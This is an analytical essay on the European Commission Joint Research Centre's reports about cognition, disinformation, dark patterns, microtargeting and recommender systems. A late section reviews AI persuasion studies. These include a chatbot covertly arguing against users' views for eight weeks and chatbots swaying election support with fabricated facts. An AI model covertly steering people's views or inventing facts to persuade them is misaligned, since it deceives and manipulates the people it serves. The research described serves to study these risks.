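# The European Commission's Joint Research Centre on online platforms, manipulation and democracy

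## The research programme and its view of political behaviour

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the science and knowledge service of the European Commission, the body that proposes European Union law. It aims to support EU policies with independent evidence, from a policy's first outline to its evaluation. Since 2019 it has published a series of reports on how people form political opinions and how online platforms affect this. Three of them deal closely with disinformation: "Understanding our political nature" (the 2019 report), "Technology and democracy" (the 2020 report) and "Fractured reality" (the 2026 report).

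The JRC advises on policy, but the commissioners decide what the Commission will propose. The JRC's reports open with a notice that their scientific content implies no Commission position. Its scientists can therefore recommend measures the Commission has not adopted, and the Commission can ignore those recommendations. The separation is only partial, because the JRC is itself a department of the Commission, its staff write or co-write the reports, and colleagues in other departments comment on drafts.

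Enlightenment 2.0 is the JRC's research programme on what drives political decisions besides reason and evidence. It starts from the Enlightenment idea that reason is the main source of political authority and legitimacy. The JRC contrasts this idea with findings from the behavioural sciences that emotions, self-interest, power and values also influence people, including voters and ministers. When the JRC first asked outside scientists for help, in March 2018, it complained that policymaking still followed the Enlightenment model of human rationality, as Research Professional News reported in *JRC wants your help with understanding policymaking* (2018). Laura Smillie, who led the programme, wrote in a post for public servants that not being rational is human and not a weakness, and that institutions should take account of it.

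Neither the call nor the post shows that governments ever followed such a rational model, and budget negotiations give some reason to doubt that they did. Tibor Navracsics, then the commissioner responsible for the JRC, made a more modest claim that is easier to defend. He said at the launch of the 2019 report that evidence makes for better policies, but that giving people more information does not guarantee better decisions, according to *JRC report says evidence-based policymaking is ‘under attack’* (Science|Business, 2019).

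### The 2019 report

Sixty experts from the behavioural sciences, the social sciences and the humanities contributed to the Joint Research Centre's *Understanding our Political Nature* (2019), which came out on 17 July of that year. It has one chapter for each of seven findings:

- Misperception and disinformation: today's information environment overtaxes people's thinking and leaves them open to false claims.
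- Collective intelligence: policymakers decide better together than alone, provided someone designs the discussion with care.
- Emotions: nobody can separate feeling from reasoning, so officials should learn to recognise both.
- Values and identities: these drive political behaviour, yet politicians and officials neither understand nor debate them properly.
- Framing and narrative: facts do not speak for themselves, and the way someone presents them shapes what others understand.
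- Trust and openness: experts and governments can win back trust by being honest about their interests and values.
- Evidence-informed policymaking: the principle is under attack and needs defenders.

The chapter on misperception rests largely on motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence that suits one's beliefs and resist evidence that threatens them. In the executive summary, Mair, Smillie and colleagues (2019) distinguish misperception from ignorance. Misinformed people think they already know the facts, so there is no obvious gap for an information campaign to fill. In the experiments the summary draws on, corrections made people's grasp of the facts more accurate but generally left their political views unchanged. The proposed remedy is for politicians to separate facts from values and spend more time debating values, which might make disputes over facts less heated.

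The JRC argues that emotions can improve reasoning as well as impair it, depending on the emotion. Angry people look for less information and become less open-minded, while anxious people are harder to mobilise but may process what they read more deeply. Officials therefore learn little from hearing only that the public is "emotional" about a policy.

Mair and colleagues apply the same scrutiny to how policymakers frame problems. Every description of a problem leaves something out, so no frame is neutral. Whoever frames a policy problem also decides which research to commission and which evidence counts, though officials may mistake this for a technical choice. The researchers suggest opening this step to the public by calling for evidence at the start of the process and counting only evidence that is open to public scrutiny.

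The 2019 report's best-known conclusion follows from all this. As the European Geosciences Union (EGU) paraphrases it, rebutting myths, checking facts and raising scientific literacy are necessary but not sufficient for good policymaking or a healthy democracy. Corrections do improve what people know, but they do not address the worry that made the false claim attractive, and people can go on believing a coherent story after its facts have been disproved.

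Other research supports the JRC's conclusion about fact-checking better than its diagnosis that motivated reasoning is the main cause. Szewach, Reifler and Oscarsson conclude in *Is Resistance Futile?*, much as the JRC did, that fact-checks improve factual beliefs but that there is limited evidence that they change preferences or behaviour. However, Pennycook and Rand, in *The Psychology of Fake News*, review evidence that people believe more of the news that favours their own side, whether true or false, yet are better at telling true from false within it. Poor judgement is associated with careless reasoning, limited knowledge and reliance on what feels familiar. Martel (2024) found something similar in a survey and in data from Community Notes, the system through which users of X attach corrections to posts. The more politically motivated participants showed more partisan bias in the posts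 they flagged, but they were at least as good as others at identifying false ones. If carelessness does much of the damage, teaching people to stop and think should help more than it would if partisan motives were the main cause.

### A contributor's criticism

One of the 2019 report's own contributors has attacked it in detail. Michelangelo Conoscenti, a linguist at the University of Turin, sat on the project's steering committee and became lead author for one discipline. In *The Joint Research Centre of the EU Commission*, Conoscenti (2025) alleges that the JRC steered the scientists towards conclusions that suited the Commission. On this account, the JRC divided the work among eight disciplines and gave public policy and sociology more people and more working days than the rest. Its templates allowed 280 characters for each key finding. Contributors then presented drafts to Commission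 departments and felt pressure to adjust them so that their ideas would reach the next round. JRC staff wrote the final text. Conoscenti's word counts show that communication and linguistics lost space to psychology in that text, and that criticism of the Commission's own communication strategy became less prominent.

Much of this is one participant's recollection, and Conoscenti has a separate grievance about an official who allegedly put a private proposal for monitoring disinformation into a Commission press release. The word counts do not fully support Conoscenti's argument, because merging eight reviews into a single book will thin out the vocabulary of each, with or without a political motive. A couple of details even suggest the opposite. The steering committee got the word "enlightenment" removed from the title, and the report that JRC staff had supposedly promoted as a counter to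 populists in the European elections of May 2019 came out in July.

The JRC described its procedure in the 2019 report, in a passage that Conoscenti reprints. The passage is relevant to the charge, though it appeared six years earlier and so is not a reply to it. Commission colleagues received early versions and could comment on them. The JRC also sent a condensed version to more than 100 experts, to check that it was faithful to the original reviews and to reduce the risk of groupthink. Nobody disputes that officials commented while the work was under way, but establishing whether their comments changed the findings would require a line-by-line comparison with the eight original reviews.

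### The 2020 report: method and limits

The 2019 report treated disinformation mainly as a problem of human thinking and did not fully examine the systems through which people now get their information. The JRC's preface to the next report, "Technology and democracy", from the Joint Research Centre (2020), identifies this as the gap to fill. The report was published in October 2020, and the first two of its twelve authors are the cognitive psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and Smillie. The team included psychologists, philosophers and specialists in network science, computational social science, mathematics and constitutional law, as well as Commission staff.

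EU policymakers asked whether anyone can regulate technologies that keep changing, whether people really behave differently online, and how to stop a minor technical tweak from having large effects on society. These questions determined which literature the authors reviewed. The authors say the result is not a systematic review, in which researchers search by a fixed protocol and account for every study that qualifies. Their approach was a sensible way to produce something officials could use within months, but readers cannot tell from the method alone whether the authors passed over inconvenient studies.

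The report also acknowledges that it relies on English-language research. Four of the five leading countries in psychology are wholly or mostly English-speaking, and none of those four is in the EU. The report argues that basic cognition hardly varies across Western industrialised countries and that Europeans use American platforms. Five of these platforms accounted for 98.5% of social media use in the EU in the year to July 2020. TikTok is not among the five, although the report counts 7,000 TikTok downloads every five minutes. The argument is stronger for attention and memory than for politics, because party systems and media differ a good deal between countries. The report partly concedes this by calling the reliance on foreign research unsustainable and asking for more European work.

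Bots and other fake accounts are also mostly absent. The authors class them as a cybersecurity issue and discuss them only where they affect human thinking in a distinctive way.

The 2020 report is organised around four "pressure points", places where online systems strain human judgement. The first is the attention economy, in which platforms compete for users' attention and sell it to advertisers. The second is choice architecture, the way designers lay out options, including defaults, wording and the effort each option takes. The third is algorithmic curation, in which software selects and ranks what each user sees, usually by predicted engagement. The fourth is false or misleading content, which is called misinformation when people share it without intending to mislead and disinformation when they do intend to.

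### Do rules built on human behaviour last?

The central argument of the 2020 report is that psychologists should have a say in regulation because the mental processes people use online change slowly, if at all. A regulator can look at the actors online, at the content they post, or at how people behave. Most policy work had concentrated on actors and content, which change so quickly that lawmakers feel they are always catching up. Rules that fit people's mental processes should keep working after today's platforms have gone.

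The argument looks right for the simplest habits. People tend to keep preselected options, and they click on the first and last items in a list more than on those in the middle. A duty to make the privacy-protecting setting the default relies on the first habit. It names no company or device, so it would apply just as well to services not yet invented.

But a rule based on a stable habit may not last, because the habit's effect also depends on the platform's design. In India in 2018, people used WhatsApp to spread false rumours about child kidnappers, and the researchers link these rumours to at least 16 lynchings and 29 deaths. WhatsApp later capped how many times a user could forward a message, which may have contributed to the absence of such killings since. If so, the cap worked without any change in human nature, but it would be useless on a service where rumours spread by another route.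 Firms can also adapt to a rule, and the researchers note that an algorithm may infer "ethnic affinity" where the law restricts the use of race.

Scientific understanding of behaviour also changes. Researchers once reported that correcting a political falsehood could make believers hold it more strongly, which became known as the backfire effect. Nyhan (2021) argues that later research and press coverage took this finding well beyond its evidence. The emerging consensus is that corrections usually help at least somewhat, though the gain often fades. A parliament that had discouraged corrections because of the backfire effect would have had to reverse its policy even if technology had not changed. The 2019 report avoided that mistake, but its reliance on motivated reasoning shows how easily a contested theory can be treated as settled. The argument from stable behaviour is best kept for well-tested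 regularities, such as people's tendency to stick with defaults, and even rules based on these need to be checked periodically to see whether they still work.

### Four scenarios for 2035

The report considers future scenarios as well as stable behaviour. An annex describes four versions of Europe's information space in 2035, which the JRC developed with people from industry, digital-rights groups, the media, universities and the Commission at a one-day workshop in March 2020. Participants listed the forces that might change the information space and voted on which mattered most. From the eleven forces selected by the vote, they chose the two most uncertain: conflict, including cyberattacks, and the shape of the economy. The four scenarios combine different outcomes for these two forces.

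| | Closed, concentrated economy | Open, interdependent economy |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | "Struggle for information supremacy": governments and dominant firms fight over the narrative, and a distrustful public retreats into entertainment. | "Resilient disorder": many competing services and lively civic groups hold out against constant disinformation. |
| Cooperation | "Harmonic divergence": strict EU rules protect a calm but slow-moving market of a few large platforms. | "Global cutting edge": open standards and strong privacy tools give users real choice in a largely trusting society. |

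The scenarios help policymakers test whether a proposal would work only in the world its drafters have in mind. They are not forecasts, and the JRC attaches no probabilities to them. A policymaker states a measure's aim and the signs that would count as success, then considers, preferably in a group, how well it would work in each of the four scenarios.

The JRC's example is a ban on microtargeting in political advertising, the practice of showing messages to narrow groups chosen by their personal data. The ban's assumed aim is to stop campaigns from choosing audiences by psychological traits. In the scenario "Struggle for information supremacy", such targeting is everywhere and governments are too close to the companies to restrain them, so the ban would probably go unenforced. In "Resilient disorder", honest campaigns would comply, but the disinformation operators who already flout weakly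 enforced advertising rules would continue. In "Global cutting edge", there is almost no behavioural targeting left to ban, apart from a trade in secret tracking tools. The ban has its best chance in "Harmonic divergence", where European regulators watch the platforms closely, though large firms still find loopholes. Across the scenarios, the ban's success depends less on its wording than on whether anyone can and will enforce it.

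The four futures are based on one day's work at the start of a pandemic, which is a thin basis, and the Joint Research Centre acknowledges that the exercise tends to reflect a single stakeholder's position. The exercise did cover automated personas that pass for humans, a subject the main text had set aside. They appear throughout the two scenarios of conflict, and in one of these a single program runs thousands of accounts at once.

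### Later publications

The programme next took up values, as announced in the 2019 report. *Values and Identities* (Scharfbillig, Smillie and colleagues, 2021) reviews the science for policymakers and offers practical tools, and the Commission ran a Eurobarometer opinion survey to accompany it. In slides from December of that year, Scharfbillig (2021) stresses that everyone has several identities at once, such as nation, profession and party. The slides also distinguish issue polarisation, which is disagreement about policy, from affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the people on the other side, and illustrate the latter with a German slogan calling for the Greens to be hanged.

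Research on public communication began in 2021 and led to a 2024 report, *Trustworthy Public Communication*, in which Smillie and Scharfbillig advise governments on how to earn citizens' trust. Smillie had earlier described the task as communicating well without using the manipulative tactics of democracy's opponents.

The JRC announced its 2026 report, *Fractured Reality*, on 16 April 2026. Mario Scharfbillig and Lewandowsky are the joint lead authors. Four of their ten co-authors had worked with Lewandowsky on the 2020 report: Stefanie Egidy, Ralph Hertwig, Anastasia Kozyreva and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen. The other six are Sacha Altay, Renee DiResta, Amy Orben, Walter Quattrociocchi, Sebastian Valenzuela and Marshall Van Alstyne.

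## When online influence becomes manipulation

The attention economy gives platforms a reason to keep people on the site longer than they had planned, whatever they are looking at. With so many sources, readers also have less time to check whether any one of them is reliable.

Unpredictable rewards can hold people's attention. A fixed schedule delivers a reward after a set time or number of attempts, while a variable schedule makes the wait uncertain. Slot machines pay out after a varying number of pulls, and psychologists find that such schedules produce the highest response rates in both people and laboratory animals. On social media, likes, messages and matches arrive at irregular moments, so people keep refreshing to check for more.

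In the 2020 report, Lewandowsky and colleagues cite an analysis of Instagram and three discussion boards in which people adjusted their posting to the likes they received, much as a theory built on animal experiments predicts. Jonathan Badeen, a co-founder of the dating app Tinder, has acknowledged that this branch of psychology inspired the app's algorithms. The posting data show that users respond to rewards, but not that anyone designed the rewards to be irregular, since likes come from other people, who would be unpredictable even if the company did nothing.

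### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Trying to steer people is not always wrong. Lewandowsky and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Susser and colleagues, distinguish three kinds of influence. Persuasion offers people reasons or incentives to weigh and leaves the choice to them. Coercion removes every option but one. Manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses to steer their decision towards the manipulator's ends, though it may leave all their options open.

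Susser's group treats concealment as the only essential feature of manipulation. On this view, friends who secretly plant articles about calories in your feed to stop you drinking have manipulated you, even if you agree that you should drink less. The group sees exploiting weaknesses and targeting individuals as ways to make hidden influence more effective. The 2020 report's definition is narrower because it requires both concealment and exploitation. Some philosophers doubt that concealment is necessary, since a guilt trip seems manipulative even when its target can see what is going on.

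A privacy-protecting default is a hard case because it works through inertia. If an app leaves location sharing off until the user turns it on, many users will never change or think about the setting. Under the 2020 report's definition, this is not manipulation, because the default protects users and does not exploit them. Under the stricter account, good intentions do not justify the default. It is acceptable only because anyone who opens the settings can see what it does and guess why it is there.

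Lewandowsky and colleagues count take-it-or-leave-it choices, such as accepting new privacy terms or deleting one's account, as an example of coercion. These choices are presented openly, and whether they force anyone depends on what the person would lose by leaving. Most people can easily switch weather apps, but a shopkeeper whose customers all order through a single platform could lose those customers. Susser's group deals with this better by asking whether the person has any acceptable alternative.

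People can know who is trying to influence them online, and why, without knowing how. The label on a political advert may tell readers which party paid for it and wants their vote, but leave out that they are seeing the advert because software has marked them as anxious, and that the party chose the message to suit this weakness.

Labels may also have less effect than people hope. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Labelling policy messages as written by an AI system or a human expert did not change how persuasive they were, even though most participants believed the labels. The labels named an author, not a sponsor or a targeting method, so the result applies only loosely to labels that disclose those. It still suggests that a label can make a message more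 honest without making it less persuasive.

### Defaults and dark patterns

The 2020 report reverses a finding about defaults. It says that consent to future health surveys rose from 48% to 96% when the default changed from opt-out to opt-in. *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) found that 48.2% agreed when they had to opt in, and 96.3% when they had to opt out to refuse. The reversal must be a slip, because the same paragraph correctly says that the number of tweets with a location attached fell sharply in the United States after Twitter made location sharing opt-in.

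Another problem with the comparison is that the wording changed along with the default. People opting in ticked a box beside "Notify me about more health surveys", while people opting out ticked one beside "Do NOT notify me". Johnson and colleagues also tried both wordings with the box already ticked, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

| Share agreeing to further surveys | "Notify me" | "Do NOT notify me" |
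|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing means no surveys | 48.2% (box empty) | 69.2% (box ticked) |
| Doing nothing means surveys | 73.8% (box ticked) | 96.3% (box empty) |

Changing only the default moved consent by 26 or 27 percentage points, while changing only the wording moved it by 21 to 23. The default therefore explains only about half of the well-known doubling in consent. The experiment was also small, with 277 people across the four versions. All of them belonged to a survey panel and were asked to agree to something fairly harmless.

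Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the second experiment from the same paper with 1,920 people. They found no overall default effect, with 60.5% agreeing when they had to opt out and 61.1% when they had to opt in. Wording had a very large effect (91.7% against 28.9%), though some of that may be confusion, since people who wanted the surveys had to answer "no" to "Do NOT notify me". The team did reproduce a well-known default effect for organ donation, but it was much smaller than in the original study (73.5% against 62.5%, compared with 82% against 42%). Defaults can clearly matter, but their strength varies too much to apply a figure from one form to another.

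The evidence on consent pop-ups is closer to what platforms do. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires consent to be freely given. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi, Veale and colleagues (2020) built a browser extension that inserted pop-ups into the websites people visited as they browsed normally. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the probability of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The JRC's 2020 report gives this as 22%, which is a different measure. A rise from 50% to 72%, for example, is 22 percentage points but a 44% increase. When the first page listed the companies that would receive the data, the probability of consent fell by 20 percentage points.

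These effects probably arose because 93% of interactions never got past the first page. Only 40 people took part, all of them living in the United States and most of them young and university-educated. Nouwens and colleagues argue that such people should cope better than most with consent forms, so the general public might do worse. Afterwards, 25 of the 40 said their answers did not match their ideal privacy settings. This is relevant to the charge of manipulation because it suggests that the design led people away from their own goals as well as changing their clicks. Larger experiments, with over 80,000 users, also found relatively strong effects from highlighting or preselecting an option, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023).

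A dark pattern is an interface design that coerces, steers or deceives users into decisions they did not intend. A crawl of 11,000 shopping sites found 1,818 dark patterns, including false urgency and items slipped into the shopping basket. One site can contain several, so the count does not show how many sites were affected. In a manual check cited by the GDPR review, 297 of 300 news sites used dark patterns in their consent notices. The results differ so much partly because the researchers looked for different things on different kinds of site. Neither count covers political campaigns, and Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how campaigns use such designs.

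### Where targeting goes too far

Advertisers have always chosen their audiences, which is why motorcycle magazines carry few adverts for cosmetics. To judge when this targeting becomes a problem, the 2020 report uses a test by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues. The criteria are how small the target group is, whether the message is political, and whether people supplied the data themselves or someone inferred it.

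Suppose a party pays to show an advert about burglary to 400 people in one town whom software has labelled anxious based on the pages they liked. The group is small, the message is political and the trait is inferred, so the advert fails every test. Lewandowsky and colleagues would call it manipulative even if every word were true. If the party shows the same advert to everyone who lists that town as their home, only the political subject still counts against it, and most people would consider it ordinary campaigning.

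A harder case is an advert aimed at 400 residents who ticked "crime" on the party's own questionnaire. The group is small and the message is political, but the residents volunteered the data, and the test has no rule for weighing these factors against each other. It can also be hard to tell what is political. Adverts for face masks would have drawn no political attention in 2019 but were highly political in some countries a year later.

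The test also does not measure concealment. If the burglary advert explained that the party had inferred the reader's anxiety, the targeting would no longer be hidden, but the answers to all three questions would stay the same. The test does capture well a common intuition about which uses of data are fair. In a German survey, 61% opposed personalised political campaigning, while 78% approved of personalised shopping.

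### Why privacy is a public good

People constantly give away information about others, so it is not enough to ask whether each person supplied their own data. Researchers used data from Friendster, a defunct social network, to predict the marital status and sexual orientation of people who had no account. Others inferred where non-users of Twitter lived from their friends on the platform. Platforms can build such "shadow profiles" from members' contact lists and the tendency of similar people to know each other.

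On Twitter, the posts of eight or nine contacts were enough to reach 95% of the attainable accuracy in predicting what someone would write next, without using any of that person's own posts. (This does not mean that the predictions were right 95% of the time.) Inferences vary widely in quality. An algorithm using Facebook likes could predict race almost perfectly, but did only slightly better than chance at telling whether a person's parents had separated before that person turned 21.

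Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that privacy is a public good. It is more like clean air than a private possession, because nobody can secure it alone and one person's carelessness harms others. People who stay off a platform cannot refuse inferences about them drawn from their friends' data, and people who delete their accounts leave traces in other people's accounts. Even a fair consent form would not solve this, because it covers only the user's own consent.

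### Does microtargeting work?

The 2020 report's summary of findings says that political microtargeting has "considerable potential to undermine democratic discourse" and that people are using it for this purpose. The chapter itself is more cautious, calling the effects on behaviour nuanced and hard to assess. Some of its evidence is weak. A former employee of the consultancy Cambridge Analytica testified that the company aimed frightening messages at neurotic voters in 2016, and Facebook boasted that the British Conservatives had reached 80.65% of its users in key marginal seats in 2015. These accounts describe what campaigns attempted and whom they reached, but they do not show that anyone changed their vote.

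In the best-known experiment, Sandra Matz and colleagues used Facebook likes to identify introverted and extraverted women, then showed them cosmetics adverts written for one personality or the other. Adverts that matched the woman's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

Critics, including Dean Eckles and colleagues, objected that the experiment did not assign adverts to individuals at random. Facebook's delivery system shows adverts to the people within an audience who seem most likely to respond, so the women who saw matched adverts may have differed from the others in more than personality. Matz's team replied that this was highly unlikely to explain the results. The 2020 report mentions the exchange only in a footnote, which calls the critiques "rebutted" and does not explain them. Yet the same chapter cites research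 showing that Facebook's delivery system skews an advert's audience even when the advertiser wants a mixed one. The critics were worried about this mechanism, so their objection deserved more space. Even if the figures are right, persuading someone to buy a cosmetic is very different from changing their vote.

Newer experiments with AI give little support to the idea of political microtargeting. In one, published in 2025, researchers tested four kinds of AI persuasion, including messages customised to the individual. All four changed people's political attitudes, but customising added little to the effect of a single generic message.

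Persuasion may depend more on supplying information than on knowing the target. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers, championship debaters and others in 18,978 conversations, and found the AI systems reliably more persuasive. After coaching, the human experts matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and likewise found that language models outperformed standard campaign adverts.

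In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect of conversations with AI remained a month later. The conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message written by the same model. However, the experiment on customised messages found little benefit from interaction, so researchers have not settled how much the conversation itself adds.

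### Open and hidden persuasion by chatbots

In most of this research, people have a conversation that is plainly meant to change their mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, also tested hidden persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

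Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) fits this pattern. Models were persuasive when researchers told them to argue a side, but their own political lean had no detectable effect when they only gave information.

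The eight-week experiment does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the topic came up, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. A chatbot that argued covertly for an hour might have been more persuasive, but its users would probably have noticed. The need to avoid notice may therefore limit how much covert influence of this kind can achieve.

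Defining manipulation as hidden influence still explains why it is wrong. People cannot weigh an influence they do not know about, and secretly trying to move them is objectionable even when it fails. But concealment seems to be a poor guide to how strong an influence will be. The chatbot whose persuasion was hidden moved opinion by 1 point, while the one that persuaded openly moved it by 21. A regulator who looked only for hidden persuasion would worry about the smaller effect and ignore the larger one.

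Being open about the aim does not guarantee honesty either. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that chatbots moved support in a US election by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, using fabricated facts as well as real ones. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By this definition, voters are being manipulated if they know that a chatbot wants to change their minds but not that its statistics are invented. Susser's group would agree, since the falsehood is hidden from the voters.

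So far the danger is mostly potential. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the large persuasive effects seen in studies have carried over to the real world. Velez and colleagues suggest this is partly because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

### Nudges and boosts

Lewandowsky and colleagues also want to use behavioural science for the public's benefit. A nudge changes how choices are presented in order to change people's behaviour in a predictable way. Nudging works with human biases, on the assumption that they are hard to fix. A boost teaches people a skill, such as checking what other sites say about a source before trusting it, and lets them decide whether to use it.

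Only some well-meant nudges pass the report's own test. Reminding people about accuracy before they share news has improved the average quality of the sources they share. The reminder is visible and invites people to think, so it counts as persuasion, or close to it. Warning labels on false stories are just as open, though they can make unlabelled stories seem more accurate.

Another of the report's examples is closer to manipulation. On Twitter, a rebuke from what looked like a white man with many followers reduced harassers' use of racist slurs. The experimenter controlled the account and had invented the man, choosing his race and popularity to influence the harassers. This influence was hidden and exploited their deference to status. It may well have been justified, but it is hard to call it anything but manipulation under the report's definition.

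Boosts are less likely to count as manipulation, because people have to take part knowingly. One example is a computer game in which players act as a malicious influencer and become better at spotting the same tricks elsewhere. A more recent example is the short lesson in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). The gains can be small, however. Asking people to explain how they know a headline is true or false made them only slightly less willing to share false headlines, and the effect was weaker for headlines they had seen before.

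Lewandowsky and colleagues warn that platforms could use measures like these to shift responsibility for disinformation and lost privacy onto users. They want such measures to complement regulation, not replace it. Their argument about privacy supports this, because training cannot give people control over what their friends' data reveal about them.

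## What algorithms do to political behaviour

A feed can push people towards hostile politics without anyone at the company intending it, unlike manipulation, which is deliberate. This happens because the ranking software, known as a recommender system, orders posts by how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or keep watching them. It estimates that likelihood from what the user and similar people did before.

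Suppose two people post about a new cycle lane. One explains the route and gets 20 likes. The other calls cyclists parasites and gets 20 likes and 60 furious replies. Software that counts replies as engagement will show the second post to more people, some of whom will also reply. Nobody designed the software to favour insults, and most of the people who replied may have hated the post.

Facebook's delivery of adverts can also become skewed by accident. In an example from the Joint Research Centre's 2020 report, fewer women than men saw an advert for careers in science and engineering, because young women cost more to reach and the software minimised costs. Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2026), in a report subtitled *How democracy can win the global struggle over the information space*, likewise argue that feeds can divide people without being designed to.

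*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's default "For You" feed with its "Following" feed, which contains only accounts the user has chosen. Toxic posts were 39.2% more common in the default feed, and polarising posts 32.3% more common. Political posts were 14.2% more common, making up about 43% of the default feed and 38% of the "Following" feed. The default feed also includes accounts the user does not follow, so some of the difference may come from the wider pool of posts rather than the ranking. An audit like this measures what users are shown, so it cannot establish how the posts affect them.

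### Anti-refugee posts and attacks in Germany

The 2020 report's most serious claim is that social media can cause hate crimes. Its main evidence is *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019), a study of 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany between January 2015 and February 2017. Müller and Schwarz counted the weekly posts mentioning refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), and estimated what share of people in each of 4,466 municipalities were active on the page. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in municipalities where a larger share of people were active on the page.

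Places with high Facebook use could see extra attacks even without Facebook, since they may have more people who are ready to attack refugees whenever the subject is in the news. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at weeks when technical faults cut people off from Facebook or the internet. During these outages, a surge in anti-refugee posts no longer coincided with extra attacks in those places.

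The method assumes that outages are unrelated to other causes of attacks, and that they affect attacks only by keeping people off social media. A storm that cut the internet and also kept would-be attackers indoors would violate the second assumption. Müller and Schwarz found no sign that outages affected attacks in any other way. They also found a similar pattern when they measured Facebook use by activity on Nutella's page, which has little to do with politics.

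According to the Joint Research Centre, halving anti-refugee sentiment on social media would have prevented 421 of 3,335 hate crimes, or 12.6%. Two-thirds of the 3,335 incidents were damage to refugee homes, while 534 were assaults and 225 were arson attacks. The estimate is a projection, since nobody tested the effect of halving hostile posts.

The 2020 report came out before the journal article, Müller and Schwarz (2021), so its figures must come from a working paper. Neither the 2019 abstract nor the published one gives the 12.6% estimate. The 2019 abstract includes the claim that outages "fully undo" the link between posts and attacks, but that phrase is not in the published abstract.

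The greater weakness is that the local evidence involves so few events. The summary statistics in the 2019 version imply that severe internet outages affected only about 300 of almost 500,000 municipality-weeks. At the average rate of attacks, those 300 would include about two attacks in total, so a handful of incidents could change the result. The nationwide Facebook outages affected many more people, but there were only eight.

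Later work supports the general claim better than the specific number. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2023) linked higher Twitter use in US counties to more anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries began. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) studied a German law that fines platforms for failing to remove hateful posts. The law reduced anti-refugee hate crimes by 1% for each standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media, partly by making it harder for attackers to coordinate. It did not change attitudes towards refugees.

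Platforms may therefore matter as places to organise as well as to spread hatred. Müller and Schwarz claimed only that social media can spread existing hostility, not that it creates such violence "out of thin air". They also did not test ranking. An outage removes all of Facebook, including private messages and groups, so their study cannot show how much of the harm comes from the algorithm.

### Can search results swing an election?

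Experiments with search engines have isolated the effect of ranking. Participants read about political candidates through a mock search engine whose results favoured one of them. According to the Joint Research Centre, the biased order shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Detailed warnings about the bias reduced the shift to 14%, and it disappeared only when the results alternated between the candidates. Ronald Robertson, who co-wrote the 2020 report, had already co-written these studies with the psychologist Robert Epstein.

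The report compares these figures with the margins in US presidential elections, half of which have been decided by less than 7.6%. The comparison exaggerates the danger because the 20% applies only to undecided voters. Suppose that a tenth of the electorate is undecided and would split evenly, and that biased results increase the number of them who support the favoured candidate by a fifth. That candidate's share of the total vote rises from 50% to 51%, a lead of two points. This could decide a close election, but the estimate assumes that every undecided voter sees the biased results and that nothing else changes their mind.

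Real voters also hear from campaigns, friends and television, and they may have weeks to forget what they read. The experiments show that people trust the top of a list even after a warning and that a search company could exploit this, but not that any company has done so in an election. The 2020 report's evidence on real search engines is less worrying, since researchers generally found little personalisation, and most of it depended on location.

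Outsiders can exploit search rankings too. Before a gunman killed 26 people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, hardly anyone had searched for the town, so there was little about it online. After the shooting, people posted large amounts of material falsely blaming the left-wing Antifa movement. Because there was almost no competing material, the claim reached the first page of results and the search engine's suggested queries.

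### The dispute over YouTube

In the 2020 report, the researchers wrote that they were "not aware of scientific dissent" from the view that YouTube's design, mainly its recommender system, aids radicalisation. They cited cases in which videos of Donald Trump led to recommendations for white supremacist videos. They also cited a large audit by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, which found that people who commented on milder channels often moved on to more extreme ones. People can also make that move through friends, links or their own searches.

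In a dissenting paper first posted in December 2019, Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev argued that YouTube's recommendations steered viewers away from radical channels and towards mainstream ones. The paper deserves consideration, though there are good reasons to doubt it. Its evidence has a serious gap, because Ledwich and Zaitsev collected recommendations without logging in and so could not see what YouTube offered to someone with a long history of watching extremists. YouTube had also promised by then to recommend fewer conspiracy videos, so their results are weak evidence of how the system worked in 2016.

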